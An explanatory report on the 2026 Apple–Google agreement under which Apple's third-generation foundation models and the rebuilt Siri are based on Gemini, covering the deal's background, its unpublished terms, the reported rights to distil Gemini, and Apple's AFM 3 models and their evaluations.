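# Terms and structure of the 2026 Apple–Google Gemini agreement

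## What the agreement is and why Apple sought it

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in a two-paragraph joint statement (Google, 2026). Under the agreement, Apple builds its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's new models power the AI features in its operating systems, above all a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, Siri. According to press reports, Apple pays Google for the technology, but neither company has published the contract.

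### Models, phones and servers

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on large amounts of text, and often images and sound, and then adapts to many tasks, such as summarising an email or working out which app should carry out a request. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. Few companies have the computing power and expertise to build a model that competes with the best. Google is one of them, and its family of models is called Gemini. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, recall that Google's early models got facts wrong and recommended glue as a pizza topping, but they count Gemini 3, the current version at the time of the agreement, among the most capable models on the market.

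Gemini is also the name of Google's chatbot app. Siri uses custom models, not that app, and the user sees only Siri. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told journalists in June 2026 that none of the app's code runs in Apple's system and that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* gives his remarks at length.

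Siri dates from 2011 (Semafor, *Apple looks to AI firms to power Siri*, 2025), and for most of the time since, it handled short commands. On 10 June 2024, Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features in the iPhone, iPad and Mac that rewrite text, summarise notifications, generate pictures and make Siri more useful (Apple, 2024). The general-purpose models behind these features are called Apple Foundation Models, and their third generation draws on Gemini.

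Some of these models run on the phone and some on servers. The main constraint on a phone is memory, because a conventional language model has to sit entirely in working memory while it runs. The smaller of the two on-device models that Apple described in June 2026 has 3 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion, but most of them stay in flash storage, and the model uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Even so, Apple (2026) restricts it to recent hardware, and an iPad or Mac needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory to run it. By contrast, the Gemini model that Apple planned to use for Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). Even at half a byte each, those parameters would fill 600 gigabytes, fifty times the minimum for an iPad or Mac, so a model of that size needs a data centre.

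Using servers creates a privacy problem because the user's question, and often the messages or photos needed to answer it, must leave the phone. Apple's solution is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests on servers without storing the user's data or exposing it to whoever operates the machines. In the new Siri, as Federighi described it, software on the phone called the System Orchestrator sends simpler requests to the models on the device and harder ones to the models in PCC. So any outside company that wanted to supply Siri's larger model had to let Apple run it under Apple's privacy rules, which is not how AI companies usually sell access to their models.

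### The Siri that came late

In June 2024 Apple said Siri would soon be able to draw on whatever information a user had on their device. For example, a user could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight details, check them against live tracking and give an arrival time. A user could also ask for the podcast Jamie had recommended without remembering whether the recommendation came in a text or an email. Such requests require several steps in the right order, and an error in any step makes the answer wrong.

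On 7 March 2025 Apple postponed these features, which it described as awareness of the user's personal context and the ability to act within and across apps (TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025). Apple said "It's going to take us longer than we thought" but did not say why, and it expected to release the features "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025).

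The evidence for a cause comes from press reports. A week later, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, who has reported most of the leaks about Apple's dealings with Google, published an account of an internal Apple meeting. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes Gurman's report that the executive in charge of Siri told staff the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Users would not trust Siri with a task like an airport pickup if it failed that often.

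Buyers also sued Apple over the delay, because it had promoted the features in its iPhone 16 advertising. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

### Looking for a supplier

Apple had previously considered a different arrangement with Google. Apple Intelligence launched with an option for Siri to pass some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and on the day of the announcement Federighi named Gemini as another possible partner, according to Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). Bloomberg later reported that Apple and Google came close to such a deal in 2024, which would have added a second branded chatbot alongside Siri. In 2025, Apple instead sought a model that would power Siri itself without being visible to users.

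Almost everything public about that search comes from press reports, nearly all of them by Bloomberg and based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (30 June 2025) reported that the candidates were OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It said Apple had talked with both and asked each to prepare a test version of its model to run on Apple's own servers.

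Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* reported on August 22, 2025, that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model, and that Google had begun training one that could run on Apple's servers. The talks were at an early stage. Apple was building two versions of the new Siri at the same time, according to the same Bloomberg reporting as quoted in Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri*. One, code-named Linwood, ran on Apple's models, and the other, Glenwood, ran on outside ones.

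Before the Gemini agreement, Google was already paying Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, Apple's web browser. It paid $20 billion for 2022, according to court documents cited in *Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022*. On 2 September 2025, the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google let such payments continue but barred exclusive contracts, according to MacRumors' *Court Allows Google-Apple Search Deal to Continue With Conditions* (2025). In December, the same judge limited default contracts to one year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). Under the Gemini agreement, Apple pays Google, and every published figure for that payment is far smaller than what Google pays Apple for search.

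One day after the September ruling, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google had formally agreed to let Apple evaluate and test a Google model. Uncertainty over the ruling had delayed a deal, according to 9to5Mac's *Google closer to powering new Siri and Apple’s AI search tool*. Apple had not yet chosen a model and was also testing its own, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025), published the same day, also described a planned "answer engine" inside Siri that would search the web and might run on Google's models.

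Apple's choice surfaced in two Bloomberg pieces at the start of November. In a weekly column quoted by Daring Fireball, Gurman wrote that Apple had held a "bake-off" between Anthropic and Google. He wrote that Apple judged Anthropic's model better but chose Google because it made more sense financially, partly because of the search relationship. On 5 November Bloomberg reported that Apple and Google were finalising an agreement at about $1 billion a year. The Gemini model would take over two functions in Siri, the planner, which decides how to carry out a complex task, and the summariser, which pulls information together. A question like the one about the flight depends most on these two functions. Other parts of Siri would stay on Apple's models.

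The November reports also explain why Apple could not wait for its own engineers. Its existing cloud model had 150 billion parameters, an eighth as many as Google's, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*, and the company was losing AI staff, including the head of the team that built its models. Apple's managers reportedly saw Gemini as a stopgap while the company developed its own 1-trillion-parameter model, which they hoped to have ready for consumer use as early as 2026. A few days later, Bloomberg added that Apple internally called the Gemini-based system AFM v10, as if it were another version of Apple's own models, according to Android Authority's *Apple reportedly doesn’t want you to know Siri will be running partly* (2025).

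Apple's stated reason for choosing Google is that its technology would provide "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. Chief executive Tim Cook told analysts this on 29 January 2026, repeating the joint statement almost word for word (transcript in Snell 2026, *This is Tim*). This seems to conflict with Gurman's report that Anthropic had won on quality, but both accounts could be true. Gruber (2025), who has written about Apple for many years, argued that the leading models were all close to one another while Siri was at least two generations behind, so Apple would give up little by taking the better-priced of two excellent models. "Foundation" may also refer to more than the quality of the answers. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google, which owns its own cloud, could perhaps give guarantees about data and intellectual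 property that OpenAI or Anthropic could not match. This was speculation in January, but it became more plausible in June, when Apple disclosed that its most capable model runs in Google's data centres.

A few days after the joint statement, the Financial Times quoted a person close to OpenAI as saying that the company had taken "a conscious decision" in the autumn of 2025 not to become Apple's custom model supplier and would concentrate on building its own AI device. The claim comes from a single source with an obvious interest in how the loss looked, and OpenAI declined to comment. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* points out that it is not clear Apple ever offered OpenAI a contract, since the wording could also mean that OpenAI had decided to refuse if asked. The timing also weakens the claim, because Apple had agreed to test Google's model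 by the first days of September, and a refusal in the autumn may have come after Apple had stopped seeking a deal with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that Apple saw OpenAI's device as a threat and preferred a less threatening supplier.

### An unpublished contract

Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies disclosed no terms on the day of the announcement. On the January call, analyst Ben Reitzes asked Cook whether Apple would get a share of revenue from the partnership, as it does in search. "We're not releasing the details of that," Cook replied. Another analyst asked whether the collaboration would change Apple's plans for its own servers, and finance chief Kevan Parekh also declined to give details.

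Without the contract, the evidence for its terms comes in three grades:

- **Stated:** Apple or Google has said it on the record. That the agreement runs for more than one year is stated.
- **Reported:** a news organisation has published it from people it does not name. Bloomberg's figure of about $1 billion a year is reported.
- **Estimated:** an outside analyst has calculated it. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, whom Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes from the Financial Times, put the contract's possible value to Google at $5 billion, and that is an estimate.

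The grades record where a claim comes from, not whether it is true. A company can make an accurate statement that omits something important. Cook, for example, gave an answer about capability but did not mention price. Bloomberg's unnamed sources correctly identified the supplier two months before either company confirmed it. But Gurman also expected that neither company would discuss the partnership publicly, and Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Gemini model would run on Apple's own servers, isolated from Google's infrastructure. Apple has since stated that its most capable model runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud. The sources may well have described the plan correctly as it stood in November, when the companies were still negotiating.

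## What the companies announced on 12 January 2026

CNBC broke the news on Monday 12 January, reporting on a joint statement that its presenter Jim Cramer had obtained, along with a sentence from Apple explaining its choice. Apple declined to comment on the terms, and Google referred CNBC to the joint statement, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*. Google posted the full statement on X and on its own news site. Both copies spell "AI" with a lower-case L instead of a capital I, which Daring Fireball took as a sign that someone had copied the text from an image.

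The joint statement Google published has four sentences and fewer than a hundred words. The first two sentences describe what the companies will build, the third gives Apple's reason for choosing Google, and the fourth is a promise about where Apple's AI features run. Apple gave CNBC nearly the same sentence as the third, with "we determined" in place of "Apple determined".

### The joint statement, clause by clause

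The companies said on 12 January that they "have entered into" a "multi-year collaboration", so they had an agreement by then. In November, Bloomberg had reported only that they were finalising one. The companies gave no start or end date. "Collaboration" has no fixed legal meaning. It could mean a licence to copy and alter Gemini, an order under which Google builds a model for Apple, or a joint engineering project. These arrangements can differ greatly in who owns the resulting model and whether Apple may keep using it after the contract ends.

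The companies agreed that Apple's next generation of models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". This commitment, the main one in the joint statement, is broader than the November reports suggested. Bloomberg had described one large Gemini model taking over two functions in Siri while other parts stayed on Apple's models. The statement covers a whole generation of Apple's models and makes no exception for the small ones that run on the phone. Although the agreement runs for several years, the commitment covers only that generation, and the companies did not say what Apple's later models would be based on.

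The companies did not say which technical method they meant by "based on". Apple could fine-tune a finished Gemini model, which means training it further to change how it responds. It could also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate Gemini's outputs or internal computations. Or Google could train a new model to Apple's specifications. A fine-tuned model would contain Google's parameters with some changes, while a distilled model need not contain any of them.

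"Cloud technology" is harder to interpret, because a model cannot be based on a data centre in the way it can be based on another model. The phrase could mean that Apple trains its models on Google's computers, or that Google's computers also run the finished models when people use Siri. The difference matters for privacy because running a model means processing users' requests, while training one need not involve their data. Google later called itself Apple's "preferred cloud provider", a phrase that neither company has defined.

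The new models will "help power" future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri "coming this year". The word "help" suggests that other models and software could also be used. The companies gave no deadline more specific than "this year", naming neither a month nor a software version. BGR's *Apple Confirms Next-Gen Siri Will Be Powered By Google's Gemini* says earlier reports had pointed to a spring release as part of iOS 26.4. The companies also did not say where the new Siri would be available. In July, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told analysts that the company had not yet been able to offer it on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and that a launch in China needed more work.

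Apple said it chose Google's AI technology after "careful evaluation" because it provides the "most capable foundation" for Apple's models. It did not name the other candidates, describe its tests or explain what it meant by "capable". Calling the technology the best foundation for Apple's own models does not imply that Gemini is the best model. A supplier's technology could be the best foundation because it is easier to adapt or to run on Apple's terms.

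Daring Fireball noted that the word "foundation" appears twice within a few words and argued that the repetition exposed an awkward fact, that Apple Foundation Models had no foundation. This may be fair as a comment on quality, but it is overstated if taken literally, since Apple already had a working cloud model of its own, though a much smaller one than the Gemini model it planned to use. The wording does reflect a change, however, because Apple's new foundation models would themselves be based on another company's.

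In the last sentence of the announcement, the companies promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute" (PCC) and keep to Apple's privacy standards. They did not say who owned the servers. PCC is a set of hardware and software protections, though many readers in January would have taken it to mean Apple's own machines. Apple later extended it to servers in Google's data centres, so the promise could hold even if a request left Apple's buildings. The sentence does not mention Google, and the companies did not say whether Google would receive user data or train its models on Siri requests, although Apple's privacy standards for PCC would rule out both.

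### "Siri becomes Gemini" and "Apple's models are based on Gemini"

If Siri had become Gemini and a user asked it when their mother's flight lands, the phone would send the question to Google's service, along with any emails needed to answer it. Google's model would write the answer under Google's terms, and Siri's answers would change whenever Google updated the model. Siri's ChatGPT option already works roughly this way, sending the question to another company's service.

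Under the announced arrangement, Google contributes earlier, when Apple builds its models. When the user asks about the flight, Apple's software sends the question to one of these models, either on the phone or in PCC. A new version of Gemini would not affect Siri until Apple used it to build new versions of its models.

The two arrangements may still produce similar answers. If Apple only lightly adjusted a Gemini model, it could accurately call the result "based on" Gemini, and users would get answers from something very close to Google's model. The joint statement is compatible with either light or heavy changes by Apple.

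Much of the early coverage blurred the distinction, usually in the headline. BGR announced that Siri would be "powered by" Gemini, then explained in the article that Gemini would power Apple's foundation models. Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* used the same phrase, then quoted the more careful wording of the joint statement. Bloomberg wrote that Google had a deal "to power" Apple's AI technology, omitting the word "help". "Powered by Gemini" is not exactly wrong, but a reader could easily conclude that Siri would send questions to Google's chatbot.

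*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a Gemini model modified for Apple's servers. It also cited a report by The Information that Apple would fine-tune Google's models and control the user interface. The headline was less precise than the article because it equated Apple's models with Google's.

Another mistake was to treat the announcement as confirming everything unnamed sources had said earlier. Saleem's *Apple Officially Confirms Google Gemini Crutch For The Revamped Siri* said that Apple had put "a seal of authenticity" on the earlier reports and, in a subheading, that "a gigantic Google Gemini model" would power the new Siri. The companies had confirmed the supplier but said nothing about the size of any model. Bloomberg's figures for the model's size and the yearly payment still rested on unnamed sources. Bloomberg,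 by contrast, attributed the price to its own reporting from the year before.

### What the statement omits

The joint statement leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to judge the deal:

- The price. The companies did not mention any payment, or even say which of them pays the other.
- The length. They gave no end date and did not say whether either side can renew the agreement or leave early.
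- Exclusivity. They did not say whether Apple may build models on another company's technology, or whether Google may offer other phone makers the same arrangement.
- The model version. They wrote "Gemini models" without a number, and did not say whether Apple gets later versions as Google releases them.
- Ownership of the resulting models. Apple's name is on them, but a name does not settle who owns the parameters or whether Apple could go on using them after the agreement ended.
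- Branding. They did not say whether Google's name would appear anywhere in Siri.

The contract almost certainly covers price and length, because a multi-year commercial agreement could hardly work without them. It may also include an exclusivity clause that the companies have kept private, but the joint statement doesn't show whether it does.

### What Apple told analysts on 29 January

On Apple's first quarterly earnings call after the announcement, held on 29 January, Cook said Apple was "collaborating with Google to develop" its next models, according to Snell's transcript. "Develop" goes slightly further than the joint statement. Apple could base its models on a finished Google product, whereas developing them with Google suggests that Google's engineers take part in the work. This inference relies on one word, but the word was in Cook's prepared remarks.

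Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how Apple had decided on Google. Cook repeated that Apple considered Google's technology the most capable foundation and added that the collaboration would let Apple "unlock a lot of experiences and innovate in a key way". He did not discuss the evaluation or the other companies Apple had considered. Reitzes had also asked about a share of revenue. Cook declined to release details of any part of the "arrangement with Google", so his answer neither confirms nor rules out revenue sharing.

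In the same answer, Cook said that "we'll continue to run on the device and run in Private Cloud Compute". Mendes wrote in *Apple confirms Gemini-powered Siri will use Private Cloud Compute* that this cleared up some of the confusion over where the models would run. But as MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* noted, Cook's description closely matched the joint statement, and he did not say whose servers Private Cloud Compute would use. Later in the call, Richard Kramer of Arete Research asked whether Apple had reserved enough data-centre capacity for the new Siri. Cook replied that demand was hard to estimate and that Apple either had the capacity or was "putting capacity in for it". He again did not say whether the capacity would be Apple's or Google's.

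The analysts mostly called the deal a partnership, while Cook usually called it a collaboration. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked how Apple's models would differ from those of outside companies, and whether their role would change now that Apple was working with one. "You should think of it as a collaboration," Cook said, adding that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff". The term implies that Apple is a co-developer rather than a customer, which is presumably how Apple prefers to be seen, but it does not specify how the two companies divide the work.

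Cook also described "what is going to power the personalized version of Siri" as a "collaboration". Mendes shortened the quotation to "The personalized version of Siri is a collaboration with Google." In the transcript, Cook is talking about the technology underneath Siri, but the shortened version makes him seem to be talking about Siri itself. The same confusion had appeared in headlines two weeks earlier.

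"Some of our own stuff" could mean anything from minor features to a full replacement for Gemini. Mendes concluded that Apple's in-house work would not affect the Gemini deal, but Cook's answer supports that conclusion only for the version of Siri due in 2026. His answer is also consistent with Bloomberg's report that Apple's managers saw Gemini as a stopgap until their own large model was ready.

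### What later calls added

On 30 April, Samik Chatterjee of J.P. Morgan asked how Apple was balancing the collaboration with Google against developing its own models. Cook said the collaboration "is going well" and that Apple was also happy with the work it was "doing independently", according to Snell's *This is Tim (and John and Kevan)* (2026). Because Chatterjee had asked specifically about models, Cook's answer is better evidence than the January remark that Apple was still building its own. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked which parts of its AI technology Apple would develop itself and which it would leave to partners. Cook answered only that Apple was investing more.

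By the next call, on 30 July, Apple had presented the new Siri under the name Siri AI. Nobody on the call mentioned Google, according to the transcript in Snell's *One last time, this is Tim* (2026). Mohan asked about the effect of Siri AI on Apple's capital spending and remarked that some requests went to Apple's own cloud and some to a third party's. Cook replied, "We use some third-party cloud and we do our own data centers ..." Finance chief Kevan Parekh had described a similar mix in January, but he was discussing Apple's data centres in general, while Cook was answering a question about Siri AI. Cook did not name the outside provider.

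John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive in September, led his first earnings call on 2 November. Apple's results release that day quotes him on "the all-new Siri AI" and does not mention Google (Apple, 2026). In prepared remarks, Apple's executives said they were pleased with the reviews of Siri AI and that it was expanding quickly to more languages. Live notes on the remarks do not mention Google either (MacDailyNews, 2026).

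## What Apple may do with Gemini, and the models it built

Apple and Google did not explain in their joint statement what Apple may do with Gemini to build models "based on" it. Almost everything public about those rights comes from unnamed sources. Apple has disclosed more about the resulting models, which it presented on 8 June 2026 at WWDC, its yearly developer conference.

### The reported rights

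In November 2025, Bloomberg's sources described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that would handle planning and summarising in Siri. It seemed to be custom-built for Apple. According to Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year*, which relayed the Bloomberg report, this Siri was unlikely to reach China, which bans Google's services, and Apple would probably use its own models there with a filter developed by China's Alibaba. Apple therefore had a reason to keep building models without Google even under this plan.

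The technology news site The Information reported on 25 March 2026 that Apple's rights to Gemini went further than an ordinary customer's. It cited one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, who said that Apple has "complete access" to the model in its own data centres and can use that access to make smaller models, either for particular tasks or to run on its devices. The Information had already reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini.

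"Complete access" could mean anything from running Gemini as often as Apple likes on its own machines to letting Apple's engineers read and change the parameters and record every intermediate calculation. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* suggests the broader meaning, since it describes Apple's smaller models imitating Gemini's internal computations, which requires seeing them. Gruber (2026) found this level of access interesting but not surprising. He thought the clearest sign that Apple was doing more than putting its own label on Gemini was its right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because Google could in principle have supplied a copy that Apple could run but not inspect.

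Apple has apparently had trouble using these rights. Google tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which does not always suit Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*. A model tuned for those uses may still be bad at finding the right email and opening the right app. MacRumors also relayed that Apple's own team was still working on models separate from Gemini, and 9to5Mac called the team's goals very unclear.

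### How distillation works

The Information called the making of smaller models distillation. Developers call the large model the teacher and the small one that imitates it the student. The student can come close to the teacher on the tasks it has practised while needing far less memory and computing power. Suppose Apple wants a phone-sized model to handle the request from its 2024 presentation, "When is Mom's flight landing?" With invented details, the process would go like this:

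1. Apple gives the teacher the question along with the material needed to answer it: an email with a scheduled landing time of 4:10 and a tracking page that shows a delay of 40 minutes.
2. The teacher writes out its reasoning. The email gives the original time, the tracking page is more recent, and 40 minutes after 4:10 is 4:50. Then it writes the answer: "Mom's flight is delayed and should land at 4:50."
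3. Apple repeats this with a great many other requests, throws out the bad answers and keeps the rest as training examples.
4. The student works through each example and predicts the next word at every position. Training software measures how far the prediction is from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters to narrow the gap.

The last step works better with more information about the teacher. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. Suppose that after "Mom's flight is" the teacher gives "delayed" 70%, "late" 25% and "cancelled" 5%. If Apple has only the finished text, it can train the student only on the word that was picked, such as "delayed", but if it also has the probabilities, it can train the student to match all three.

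The difference shows up when two students both give "delayed" 50% but disagree about the rest:

| | "delayed" | "late" | "cancelled" | Penalty from the text alone | Penalty from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Student A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Student B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Student B would tell many users that a late flight had been cancelled. The teacher's probabilities show this immediately, but the students look equally good when judged by the text alone.

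The standard formula, which goes back to a 2015 paper by the Google researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, combines the two penalties:

L = (1 − α) × [−ln q(y)] + α × T² × Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

L is the total penalty, which training reduces as far as possible. In the first part, y is the word that comes next in the example, and q(y) is the probability the student gives it. The second part compares the teacher's probability Pᵢ with the student's Qᵢ for each word i in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when every pair matches. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much each part counts.

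T, the temperature, evens out the probabilities. If zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for word i, then Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and Qᵢ comes from the student's scores in the same way. The table uses the ordinary probabilities, where T = 1. At T = 2 the teacher's 70, 25 and 5% become about 54, 32 and 14%, so the student learns more from the unlikely words. Higher temperatures also weaken the adjustments to the student, and the factor T² makes up for that.

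### What Apple gains from having the model itself

A company that buys answers through a public interface usually gets the text and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely words. It can still distil, and it could estimate the teacher's probabilities by repeating a question and counting the answers. If it sent the flight question a thousand times, about 700 answers would continue with "delayed" and 250 with "late". But it would pay for a thousand requests to learn about one position in one sentence, and it would rarely see the less likely words. A company that runs the teacher on its own machines can record every probability at every position in one pass.

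It can also record the teacher's internal calculations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A developer can train the student to reproduce these lists by adding another penalty, for example ‖Wh − H‖². Here H is the teacher's list at some layer, h is the student's shorter list at a matching layer, and W is a grid of numbers, adjusted during training, that converts h to the length of H. The student then learns from the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its answers. According to 9to5Mac, this can work better than imitating the answers alone.

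A small model trained on Gemini's answers and written reasoning is learning from text. It may learn to solve problems in a similar way, but the developer never compares the numbers inside the two models. MacRumors describes Apple training small models this way, but blurs the distinction by concluding that they learn Gemini's internal computations.

With the model itself, Apple could also fine-tune Gemini before distilling it, so that the teacher already answers the way Siri should. This would help with the reported mismatch between Gemini's specialities and Apple's needs. Apple could also start the student from the teacher's parameters, for instance by removing some of Gemini's layers and retraining the rest. The resulting model would be distilled from Gemini and also contain part of it.

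AI companies' standard terms often forbid customers to train competing models on a model's answers, so Apple probably needed Google's permission even to distill from Gemini's text output. Neither company has disclosed what that permission covers.

### The five models

At WWDC, Apple presented the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3, a family of five. The descriptions in this table come from Apple:

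| Model | Parameters | Main uses | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Everyday text and image tasks | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices, dictation | Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed | Apple chips, in Private Cloud Compute (PCC) |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not disclosed | Creating and editing images | Apple chips, in PCC |
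| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning and tasks that require using several tools | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, in PCC |

According to 9to5Mac, the D in ADM stands for diffusion, a technique that makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

Apple did not give sizes for the server models, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them is the 1.2-trillion-parameter model that Bloomberg reported. Cloud Pro is the obvious candidate, because Apple uses it for the kind of multi-step work that Bloomberg attributed to the planner, and it is the only one of the five models that Apple did not build for its own chips. But the companies had seven months after November to change the plan, and they did change where the largest model would run.

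Several of the designs are clearly Apple's. Core Advanced uses Instruction-Following Pruning, which Apple's researchers developed. Some parts of the model are always active, but it also has many "experts", groups of parameters that it uses only when needed. A small separate network selects a set of experts based on the request, loads them into working memory, and periodically re-evaluates the selection as the model generates its answer. A typical model with experts selects new ones for every token, which would be far too slow if they had to be loaded from flash storage each time.

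Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured how this works on a Mac. The model picked experts about every 32 tokens. Its 20 billion parameters took up 4.95 gigabytes of storage, or about two bits each. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety models together used about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with roughly 15 for an openly available model of the same class. Apple had already compressed its previous on-device model to two bits per parameter, according to its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

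AFM 3 Cloud also has an Apple predecessor. Apple's 2025 report introduced a server design that divides the network into parallel tracks and uses experts within them, and Apple describes AFM 3 Cloud as a refinement of that design. If Cloud or Core Advanced does contain Gemini's parameters, Apple must have rearranged them to fit these designs, which is possible but takes more work than fine-tuning a finished model.

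### How Apple trained them

In its short account of the training, Apple says it began with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It greatly scaled up this stage, using Google's TPU chips. The models "shared a common initial foundation", then diverged to suit their different designs and tasks, and some gained abilities such as understanding audio or generating images. Next came supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and several rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Finally, Apple compressed the models, training them with less precise parameters so that they would lose little accuracy.

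Apple's research post names Google as a collaborator but does not mention Gemini or distillation. At a press talk the same day, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had trained four of the models, all except Cloud Pro, on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple has therefore said publicly that it uses Gemini's outputs to train its own models, whereas The Information had reported only that it could.

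"Refined" suggests that Apple used Gemini's outputs late in training, probably as example answers for fine-tuning. Those answers would count as synthetic data (data generated by a model or other software), which Apple lists among its training material. Gemini may also have scored the new models' answers during reinforcement learning. "Outputs" could cover the probabilities as well as the text, but would not naturally include the numbers inside the model. So Subramanya's remark does not confirm that Apple copied Gemini's internal computations, even if the contract allows it.

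Apple does not explain what the "common initial foundation" is, or whether Google supplied any of it. A 3-billion-parameter language model and an image generator cannot contain the same parameters in the same arrangement. Apple may have trained one network, then cut it down for the phone and expanded it for the server. Or the foundation may just be shared training data and a shared vocabulary.

### How good the models are

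Apple's main evidence of quality is a set of comparisons by its own graders. They saw answers from a new model and from its 2025 predecessor to the same prompt and chose the better one. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and the old server model on 8.7%. The remaining 26.6% were presumably ties. The other comparisons came out the same way, with smaller margins:

| Comparison with the earlier version | New preferred | Old preferred |
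|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, image understanding | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% |

For AFM 3 Core's image understanding, Apple reported only that graders preferred the model more than 61% of the time, excluding ties. That figure isn't directly comparable with the model's 45.6% for text, which includes ties. Without ties, the text result would be about 66%. AFM 3 Cloud's results on the same basis would be 88% for text and 80% for images, so the gains were much larger on the server than on the phone.

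Apple also had graders score answers one at a time. Overall satisfaction was about 36% higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for its predecessor, and Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than Cloud on text and 14% higher on images. The modest gap suggests that the ordinary server model handles most of Apple's test prompts nearly as well as the largest one, but Apple did not publish the underlying scores, so readers cannot tell how much room for improvement was left. Listeners rated Siri's new voice 4.15 out of 5, up from 3.87, and Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable.

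These results show that the models improved, but not how they compare with competitors' models. Apple tested unfinished versions, used its own staff and compared them only with its own models. The old server model was also a weak baseline. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) tested it from outside Apple on standard benchmarks. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model did noticeably worse than Apple had reported. With no examples but an instruction to reason step by step, its results were close to Apple's. It was well behind the leading models in both cases. Apple's figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from Gemini, because Apple changed the designs, the scale of the training and the post-training methods at the same time.

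Subramanya told the press that Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", according to 9to5Mac's transcript. This is the only public comparison with Google's models, and Apple has published no figures to support it. Apple promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but does not appear to have published it by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple had not released a model card for Core Advanced either. Developers usually publish this basic description with a model. Core Advanced came last of four models in maths in Simon's tests, though Apple's guide for developers advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

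### What "based on Gemini" means

Apple's wording in June differed slightly between documents. Its press release, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple’s WWDC Announcement of the New Apple Intelligence System* (2026), describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". The research post uses the same phrase but leaves out Gemini. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, by Apple's security engineers, says that Apple worked with Google to use "the technologies behind" Gemini. That could include Gemini's training methods and software, and it would be accurate even if Apple had used none of Gemini's parameters.

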